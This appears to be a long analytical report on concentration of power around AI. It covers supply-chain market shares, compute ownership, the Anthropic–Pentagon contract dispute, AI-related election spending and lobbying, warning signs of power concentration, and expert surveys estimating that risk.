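| Raw materials | Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Chipmaking equipment | All equipment for chip factories | Five firms, 70% | Not available | Not available |
| Chip production | Most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | Not available | Not available |
| Chip production | Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
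| Chip production | High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | Chips that run AI models | One firm, 86% | Not available | Not available |
| Cloud | Rented computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Frontier models | Use on one platform | One firm, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Chip factories also need many other machines, and five companies sell 70% of all chipmaking equipment. If those five had equal shares and the rest of the market consisted of tiny firms, the index for all chipmaking equipment would be only about 1,000. The market for extreme-ultraviolet machines alone is a better guide to who could stop the production of advanced chips, because a factory can't replace a missing ASML machine with other equipment.

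Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced processors. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also does about 90% of the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory. Akimitsu gives no market concentration index for the AI chips themselves, but a supplier with 86% of a market adds about 7,400 to the index on its own.

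That supplier is evidently Nvidia, and 86% may overstate its position. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed itself. Google's own chips would therefore account for about 19% of the total, leaving at most 81% for Nvidia. The 86% and 81% figures cover different periods, but the 86% probably leaves out some chips that companies design for their own use. Nvidia also depends on a few customers large enough to bargain with it, especially if they can design their own chips. Epoch AI reports that the four or five largest made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

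Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent them out. The three largest earn 63% of the revenue, but the index is 1,410, below the threshold. Electricity may be the harder limit on new data centres. According to Akimitsu, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, compared with under two years in 2008. Companies that have already secured power therefore have an advantage that market shares don't measure.

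The score for frontier models is the least reliable. It is based on activity on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models from many developers. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of that activity, which suggests OpenRouter's users are unusual. The figures also exclude ChatGPT use, although OpenAI serves around a billion people through its own products. If one developer accounted for half of all AI use, its share alone would add 2,500 to the index and put the market well above the threshold.

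The study does not score applications, such as coding tools and customer-service software. Scoring them would be hard because ChatGPT, for example, is both an application and a way of selling OpenAI's models. A hundred applications could also rely on the same model, so counting the companies that sell them would make the application layer look much more competitive than it is.

### Does concentration really rise towards the raw materials?

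Akimitsu's study is a preprint by a single author, and its main result depends partly on switching units. The scores for models, cloud, memory, packaging and ASML's machines compare companies, but the score for gallium compares countries, and China's gallium could come from many separate companies. If we compare countries for models too, their score was about 2,980 in 2023 and 5,540 in 2026, which is higher than the score for memory. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models.

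The pattern is still visible in the markets where the study compares companies, but it is uneven. Silicon wafers, the discs on which factories make chips, come further up the supply chain than packaging. Five firms make 90% of them, so the index could be as low as 1,620.

The markets also differ in breadth. Packaging and extreme-ultraviolet printing are single steps with no good substitute, whereas "cloud" covers many kinds of computing. Akimitsu argues that a market should include only products that customers can switch between, and that the two single steps meet this test. That seems right, but the test could also split the model market into smaller ones. For example, a bank that wanted an AI to find unknown flaws in its systems in April 2026 could not have replaced Claude Mythos Preview with the cheapest chatbot on OpenRouter.

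Akimitsu grades the figures by how directly they were observed. The US government publishes gallium statistics, market-research firms estimate the shares for memory and packaging, and OpenRouter's figures are a stand-in for total use. Where a source groups small producers together, Akimitsu leaves them out of the sum of squared shares, so the true index is at least as high as the published one. Such choices affect the highest scores least, because a company with 90% of packaging adds 8,100 to the index however the rest is divided.

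### Who owns the computing power, and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is evidence that ownership is highly concentrated and has become more so, but the estimates cover less than two years and omit some owners.

Five companies from one country could own most of the world's AI computing power while the index stayed below the antitrust threshold of 1,800. Google's 25% share contributes 625 to the index. The other four companies hold 46% between them, which would add about 530 if split equally, for a total of about 1,150. If their shares were as unequal as possible without any exceeding Google's, the total would be about 1,700. Both totals assume that many small owners hold the other 29%.

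Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google and Meta also use their chips for other products, and Google rents many to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

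| Developer | Central estimate, in H100s | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used more computing power than the other. Together, the five developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so the five used at most about 40% of the total.

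The leading developers' share of the world's computing power could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's total partly because others held so much of it. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, once the leading developers use a much larger share. They could then grow only as fast as the world builds data centres, unless they outbid each other and everyone else. A developer with a lot of money would have an advantage in the bidding even if its model were no better.

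Spending on AI data centres and equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's figures. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Most of that is rent for equipment that other companies own.

Developers' revenue is harder to compare. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August. This figure is unaudited. Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by scaling up recent sales to a full year, so Anthropic may not have earned that much in any twelve months.

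Revenue can also go to a company that didn't build the model. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and used to give OpenAI 20% of the revenue. OpenAI stopped receiving any of it after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A ranking of developers by revenue would credit all that use of OpenAI's models to Microsoft.

### How often the lead changes

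The leading model has changed often since early 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Half of them led for about seven weeks or less, and none led for 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. However, the count tracks models rather than companies, so a model's lead can end when its own developer releases a higher-scoring one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, and its o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. It also appears to have led from December 2025 until at least June 2026, with a series of new models. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, and on the scores it had published a few weeks earlier,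 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead for two weeks of that period. Some leads are also too small to be statistically significant.

Even so, OpenAI's rivals stayed close. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it scored 161.0, against 161.3 for OpenAI's best model. A customer would probably not notice a gap that small, and the next release could have reversed it.

Open-weight models also put pressure on the leaders. Epoch AI measured how far they lagged on each day from January to late May 2026 by counting back to the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older closed one.

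The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking. It averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on more recent tests of specific skills, at six to seven months for hacking and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus on improving public scores, so the true lag may be longer than four months.

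A model several months behind the leader can still take its customers if it is good enough for their work. Cloutier and colleagues argue that this happened in the summer of 2026. They say GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which attracted wide attention in January 2025.

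Both of these models are Chinese. Chinese organisations also released more frontier models than American ones in 2025, 79 against 68, in the data Akimitsu uses. But according to Epoch AI, every model to top its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The number of releases is a poor guide to who has a technical lead, because it gives a tenth-best model the same weight as the best one.

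### Why rival developers can depend on the same few suppliers

Developers can overtake each other every few months partly because they can all get the same equipment. A new leader usually runs its model on chips from Nvidia or Google, with memory from one of three firms, so its success does not change the suppliers' position. Fierce competition among developers can strengthen the suppliers, since every developer that wants to catch up has to buy more from them.

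These suppliers have narrower power than developers do. ASML could refuse to sell a machine, but it can't tell a developer what its model should do. It also depends on customers such as TSMC, which buys many of its machines. A refusal would also take time to have an effect, because chips already in use would keep running. A cloud company could cut off a developer's computing within minutes, yet cloud scores much lower on the index, because the index measures how few suppliers there are and not how quickly customers would feel the loss.

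It also doesn't measure whether a supplier could profit from its position by raising prices. Akimitsu points out that the effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of total cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. But a chipmaker that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip at all, so the threat from such a supplier is that it might stop selling.

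China has already used its gallium supply as leverage. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. American antitrust officials can't break up another country's gallium industry, so governments respond with export controls of their own or subsidies for new producers.

A near-monopoly also matters less if other producers can replace its supply quickly. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's ore but recover almost none of the gallium in it. By one estimate that Akimitsu cites, existing ore and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as is now produced. China's 99% share is therefore due more to its having built the recovery equipment than to its ore reserves. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped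 producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived, so new plants may need government support to survive. ASML's position would probably last longer, because a rival would have to learn to build one of the most complicated machines in the world.

Competition among developers makes it less likely that one will keep a technical lead, but it offers little protection against concentrated power if a government controls a supplier they all need. Competition would also offer less protection if one developer got most of the chips, because rivals with equally capable models could run far fewer copies of them.

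### What market shares leave out

The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. If the market is the computing power used by the five leading developers, the index is about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. If it is all the world's AI computing power, the same five companies contribute only about 370 to the index. The first figure is more relevant to who could train the next frontier model, and the second to whether a hospital or university can get computing power at all.

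Investments between companies can make them less independent than their market shares suggest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, although Google also competes with Anthropic. A company that owns 15% of a rival gets back 15 cents through its stake for every dollar of profit it loses to that rival, so it has slightly less reason to compete. If it also controlled the rival, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration should count the two as one firm. For two developers with market shares of 19% and 15%, this would raise the index by 570, even if customers bought exactly what they had before. A small stake without control affects competition much less, but the index ignores it completely. The FTC has studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, partly because they could affect who gets computing power.

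Long contracts can also keep newcomers out. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power through long-term agreements. Suppose four cloud companies each have a quarter of the world's capacity, and existing customers have reserved 90% of it for the next five years. The concentration index is 2,500 with or without those reservations, but a newcomer can compete only for the remaining 10%. If a contract also gave one developer exclusive use of the newest chips, its rivals could be unable to match its next model even if they had the money.

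The same contracts can leave a developer dependent on its competitors. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops its own models, has begun renting computing power to Anthropic and Google. In Barnett's example, Amazon's cloud business had good reason to let its customers decide what ran on its servers. A provider that also builds frontier models has a stronger motive to favour its own models, although it would lose rental income and probably other customers' trust. Which company needs the other more depends on how long the contract lasts, who can end it and how easily the customer could switch providers, and market shares don't measure these things.

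Unreleased models are the largest omission when market shares and public rankings are used to measure private access to AI. An unreleased model has a market share of zero, however much its developer gains from it. Epoch AI can score only models with enough published results, and it notes that leading developers don't always release their best ones. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from late February 2026, so the company may have had the best model for part of the time that OpenAI led the public ranking.

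Some of the computing power behind AI models appears in estimates of total use but not in sales. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. If it moved more chips from serving customers to research, its market share could fall while its next model improved faster. An analyst who looked only at market share would conclude that OpenAI was falling behind.

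## Signs of power that market shares miss

A developer with a small share of the AI market could have great influence over a government whose army has built its software around that developer's model. To find such cases, assessors have to measure relationships as well as resources. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a 2025 paper by Rachel Kim and four co-authors, proposes doing this with a composite index, which combines many indicators into one score or a few. An OECD handbook lists ten steps for building such an index. The paper takes only the first, developing a theoretical framework, and gives no scores.

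### An index of who can influence whom

The framework has four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Assessors would examine every pair in both directions, because a company may have more power over a university than the university has over the company. They would describe each relationship using Dahl's four dimensions (bases, means, scope and amount, the last of which the paper calls "degree") and its costs to both sides. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

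| Group | Bases | Means | What it could change (scope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | Its role in teaching and research | Training researchers, shaping peer review | Which problems companies work on |
| Civil society | Data, public attention, policy expertise | Audits, lawsuits, campaigns | Whether companies follow a standard |
| Technology sector | Money, data, compute, models, expertise | Hiring academics, funding research, shaping debate on AI law | Whether governments pass laws that suit it |
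| Government | Budgets for buying AI | Laws, regulation, procurement | What companies may build and sell |

Degree is the hardest dimension to assess because it is the change in probability that Dahl struggled to measure. To gauge academia's power over companies, the paper suggests looking at how far companies adopt academic teaching and research priorities. It also mentions counting an actor's press releases to measure its means of influencing the political agenda. A company could issue hundreds of releases that nobody reads, and the paper concedes that the count wouldn't fully capture this ability.

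Actors are more likely to use power when they lose little by using it. The paper describes the weaker side's losses in two ways, as what it loses by complying in the text and as what it loses by refusing in the diagram. An index would have to measure these separately, because a large loss from refusing makes people give in, while a large loss from complying makes them resist.

Experts from all four groups would choose the final indicators using a version of the Delphi method. They would first discuss openly what the index should capture, then answer questionnaires anonymously. After each round, the organisers would summarise the answers and the support for each idea, and the experts could revise their views until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity is especially useful because some participants would have power over others, as when a company funds an academic's laboratory. But agreement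 among experts doesn't make an indicator accurate, and company staff would help decide how to measure their employers' power.

The index would also grow quickly if assessors divided its groups into individual actors. Four groups have 12 one-way relationships. Replacing the technology sector with ten companies would raise that to 156, and with six dimensions for each relationship, assessors would have more than 900 entries to update. Without that split, the index would treat OpenAI and a three-person start-up as one actor. Either way, it would miss a shift of power from a company's board to its chief executive.

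The paper deliberately covers only power that someone exercises over someone else. A developer that had never used its unreleased model against anybody would therefore score only on bases. The paper's early conclusion that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups also relies on bases: cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. But bases alone aren't power, and widely available models could just as well spread power as concentrate it.

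### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only custom AI platform deeply integrated into classified US defence networks, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. It was part of Maven, Palantir's target-identification system, and the military reportedly used it during strikes on Iran. In a dispute with the US Department of Defense that year, Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes, and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused.

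| Dimension | Anthropic's power over the department | The department's power over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | A model already built into classified systems | Large contracts and legal authority over suppliers |
| Means | Contract terms and the model's training | The supply-chain label, which also affects contractors |
| Scope | Surveillance and autonomous weapons | The uses Anthropic allows, and who buys from it |
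| Degree | Low, since the department left instead of accepting the terms | Apparently low on the terms, high on contractors' purchases |
| Cost of using it | Contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars | Months of work to replace Claude, and a lawsuit |
| Cost to the other side of refusing | The same months of work | The same lost contracts |

The Pentagon had planned to take six months to move its classified work off Anthropic's models. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, its research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Two weeks later, Anthropic lost its legal challenge to its designation as a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's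 designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

An assessor who looked only at bases of power in March would have given Anthropic a high score. But Anthropic had little power over the terms, mainly because OpenAI and xAI had models that could replace Claude. If Anthropic had been a year ahead of them, the department would have had to choose between accepting Anthropic's terms and using a much weaker model. The US government also had other means of pressure, such as the export controls that delayed Fable. It later lifted those controls, according to Kommersant's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times report.

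### How weights change the ranking

Someone who wants a single score has to decide how much each indicator counts. Suppose developer A scores 90 out of 100 on compute and 20 on political influence, while developer B scores 50 and 70. If both count equally, B leads by 60 to 55. If compute counts for 70% of the total, A leads by 69 to 56. For any weight $w$ on compute, A leads if:

$$90w + 20(1-w) > 50w + 70(1-w)$$

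This is true when $w$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. So two assessors with the same data would disagree about who is more powerful if one gave compute a weight of 50% and the other 60%. Neither weight is correct in general. Compute should probably count for more if the concern is who will train the next model, and political influence if it is who could block a law.

The way scores are scaled can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the most influential developer always scores 100 on political influence, and a new developer arrives with twice the previous leader's influence. Everyone else's score halves, so A's falls to 10 and B's to 35. With equal weights, A now leads B overall by 50 to 42.5, although neither company has changed.

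An average also lets a high score make up for a low one. That may be wrong for power, since a company with large data centres but no political allies could have them nationalised. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root penalises such imbalances, and puts B ahead by 59 to 42. *The AI Power Disparity Index* would publish the score for each dimension alongside any total, which seems wise because readers could then see the 90 and the 20 and choose their own weights.

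### Election spending

In the 2026 US midterm elections, people with a stake in AI funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First, which received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

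| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's New York primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is a case of Dahl's chameleon. It is poor evidence of great influence because the network backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

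Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost with 35% of the vote to the winner's 39%, although his side's network spent nearly twice as much as the other. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help elect a governor who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

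These totals leave out much larger personal donations. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Counting all of this as AI money would exaggerate the industry's political effort, since Musk also makes cars and rockets, but leaving it out could hide the most influential donors. Musk got little for his money in Texas, where he spent about $224 million supporting Republicans but Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

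Money may work better for blocking laws than for deciding who gets elected. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block them. If Congress repeatedly failed to pass AI rules that most voters wanted, that would be a better sign of the industry's power than its spending. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC survey in which 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes relevant rules. But Congress also fails to pass many popular bills unrelated to AI, so one failure would be weak evidence.

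### Lobbying

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record. These add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), the companies' different accounting methods make an exact comparison impossible.

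The record lobbying sums are less alarming when compared with older companies' spending. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Much of the increase could be young companies catching up. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that lobbying disclosures don't show whether a company changed any decision or which side it took on the topics it listed.

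On the other hand, lobbying costs these companies so little that their current spending is a poor guide to what they could do. At the revenue rate reported for August, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $7,700 it took in. A lobbying budget a hundred times larger would still be only about 1.3% of its revenue. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI already employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

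The results of lobbying are better evidence of AI companies' power than the amount they spend on it. The companies tried to persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI and failed, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. If they began to win such disputes against clear public opposition, that would be stronger evidence of power than another quarter of record spending.

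### Dependence on a single supplier

How much a government depends on an AI supplier is better measured by how long a replacement would take, and what would stop working in the meantime, than by how many suppliers it has. A ministry with a single supplier could replace it in a week if its staff only used the model to summarise emails. But a ministry that reached four suppliers through the same contractor's software could be unable to switch. For Claude at the Pentagon, the replacement time was about six months, which would be a long time during a war.

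Contracts can also make a government seem more dependent on AI than it is. One US official told Vincent that they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. Officials who get so little from a model could manage without it, though they will probably become more dependent as their tools improve.

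Countries without a frontier developer depend on foreign governments as well as foreign companies. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises a July 2026 article by the analyst Emanuele Rossi, who wrote that US allies can't be sure of access to American models that their security may come to rely on. Rossi also noted that Sam Altman had held bilateral meetings with heads of government at the G7 summit in June, under a protocol normally associated with states. These meetings fit Domhoff's fourth indicator, a reputation for power, but leaders also meet famous people for publicity.

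### Who can audit a developer, and who can direct its models

An outside audit limits a developer's power only if the auditor can see what the developer would prefer to hide. An assessor could ask whether auditors may test models before staff use them widely, whether they choose their own tests, whether they can publish without permission, and who can dismiss them. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised outside audits in an agreement with the White House. Infobae describes the agreement as self-regulation. A company that hires an auditor voluntarily can dismiss it for being too critical.

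Government bodies can demand more information from AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about security incidents. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, asked Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic. If the same officials buy the models, punish suppliers and receive the incident reports, increasing oversight of companies could give those officials more power.

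If a developer let an auditor test one model but refused access to the next, that would be an early warning. It could also be a false alarm, because the developer might have been short of time or worried about leaks.

To assess power inside a company, it would help to know how many people can use the strongest model without safeguards, whether the company logs the chief executive's use like everyone else's, and how many people must approve a change to the model's instructions. Outsiders can see little of this, but they can sometimes tell whether staff can still restrain their leaders. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after a backlash among OpenAI employees. That is encouraging, but such a backlash may have less effect as AI takes over more of the research.

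If a company suddenly restricted access to its best model, that would be a warning sign, although companies also have good reasons to do this. In October 2026, OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI arrested. If a company responded to such a discovery by cutting the number of staff with access to its best model from 1,000 to 50, it would look to outsiders much like a company whose chief executive wanted the model for private use. An assessor could better tell the two apart by asking whether the new rules also applied to the chief executive.

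### Automation of armies and police

Spending on military AI is a misleading sign of whether a ruler still needs soldiers who could refuse orders. An army could spend billions on software that schedules repairs and still need as many soldiers as before to storm a parliament. Maven is more significant than such software because it helps choose targets, though people still act on its output. China is also integrating AI into logistics, decision support and autonomous systems, according to Rossi.

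Ideally, an assessor would count how many people have to cooperate before a government can use force against its own citizens. Governments publish the size of their armies and police forces, but staff numbers can fall for many reasons, including tight budgets. If a police force replaced half its clerks with AI, it would employ fewer people but still depend on its officers' cooperation as much as before. Replacing a few hundred riot police with machines could matter far more, even though it would barely change the total.

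### Democracy scores

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate conditions such as press freedom and the independence of courts. It combines their answers into scores for nearly every country, including a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. These scores could show whether rulers have escaped the usual checks on their power, whatever technology they used.

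V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. The decline in democracy began long before governments could have used today's AI models, so it should not be attributed to AI. It may also be smaller than it looks. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of it in more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and suggested that the experts who rate countries might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers dispute this.

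V-Dem's democracy scores normally come out in March and cover the previous calendar year, so an event in January would first affect a published score about 14 months later. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, AI could by then handle tasks about 11 times as long. V-Dem's categories can lag much further behind. It has classed Hungary as an autocracy only since 2018, eight years after Viktor Orbán returned to power, though the country's score had been falling for most of that period.

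Some changes might not lower the scores. If a government kept holding elections and obeying its courts while machines replaced the people who could have resisted it, experts could reasonably give the country the same score as before. Country scores also aren't designed to detect power held by a company.

### Which signs would come early

The signs that could come early enough to act on are also the hardest to observe.

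| Sign | When it would probably appear | Change that would justify an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the strongest models inside a company | Before power shifts | Senior leaders exempt from logging or approval rules |
| Audits | Before | An auditor loses access it used to have |
| Dependence on one supplier | Before | Replacement would take longer each year |
| Automation of force | Before, perhaps by years | A domestic force could act with very few people |
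| Election spending and lobbying | Before or during | One side keeps winning against public opinion |
| Democracy scores | Mostly after | A sharp fall across several measures |

A company could spend on politics at almost any stage of gaining power. A weak company may spend heavily because it fears regulation, while one that officials already obeyed would have little reason to spend anything. A fall in lobbying could therefore mean that a company had lost interest in influencing policy, or that it could now get what it wanted without lobbying.

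Early signs would produce many false alarms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of developers were really moving towards dangerous control by one person. Suppose also that a certain warning sign appeared at 90% of those developers and at 20% of the others. The probability that a developer showing the sign was dangerous would be:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.2} \approx 4\%$$

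Two independent signs of this quality would raise the probability to about 17%, and three to about 48%. That would be enough to justify asking the company hard questions, but not to accuse anyone. Real signs would often be less independent. A single spy scare could lead a company to restrict its staff's access, turn away an outside auditor and lobby for secrecy rules in the same month, and an assessor who counted these as three independent signs would be far too confident.

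## Expert surveys and probability estimates

How worrying a warning sign should be depends on how likely the danger was to begin with. No small group has yet used AI to take over a country, so nobody can estimate that probability by counting past cases. Instead, researchers have surveyed many experts, and a few writers have worked out more detailed estimates of their own.

### A survey of 272 experts

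*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The researchers invited 826 people, found through conferences, publications, professional contacts and other participants' recommendations, and 163 took part. The rest volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Everyone needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

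The experts answered anonymously in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three. From the second round on, participants could read one another's reasons.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk might cause by September 2030. They did this once for a world that takes no new measures against AI risks, and again for one that makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Eighty experts said they knew about "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which Saeri and colleagues defined as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, so that benefits are shared unfairly and inequality grows.

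| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | 95% interval | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

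These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. Their scores are so close that the order among them means little, but power centralization was clearly near the top of the 24. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization, which put it second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been named by 12.5% of them.

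The experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which reinforces their position. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies.

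### How far the experts disagreed

The interval from 12.1% to 24.8% describes the uncertainty about the average answer. Individual experts differed much more. If all 80 answered, we can work back from the interval to the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, in percentage points:

$$\frac{24.8 - 12.1}{2 \times 1.96} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 29$$

Answers can't go below zero, so a spread of 29 points around an average of 18% means that most answers were probably low and a few very high. For example, if 65 experts had said 5% and the other 15 had said 75%, the average and spread would have been about the same, even though no expert had answered 18%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and that they disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, including this one.

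The experts may also have had different catastrophes in mind. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or led to "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. They rated an authoritarian takeover of a single country one level lower, as "severe". So an expert who expected AI monopolies to cost their customers more than $100 billion and one who expected a permanent world dictatorship could have given the same answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent.

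The average could well be too high. People who are worried about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its risks, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones they worry about most. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) did. But the experts answered before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came out, and some might give higher figures today.

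### The chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post written for Forethought's newsletter, gives a much narrower estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of that estimated risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company.

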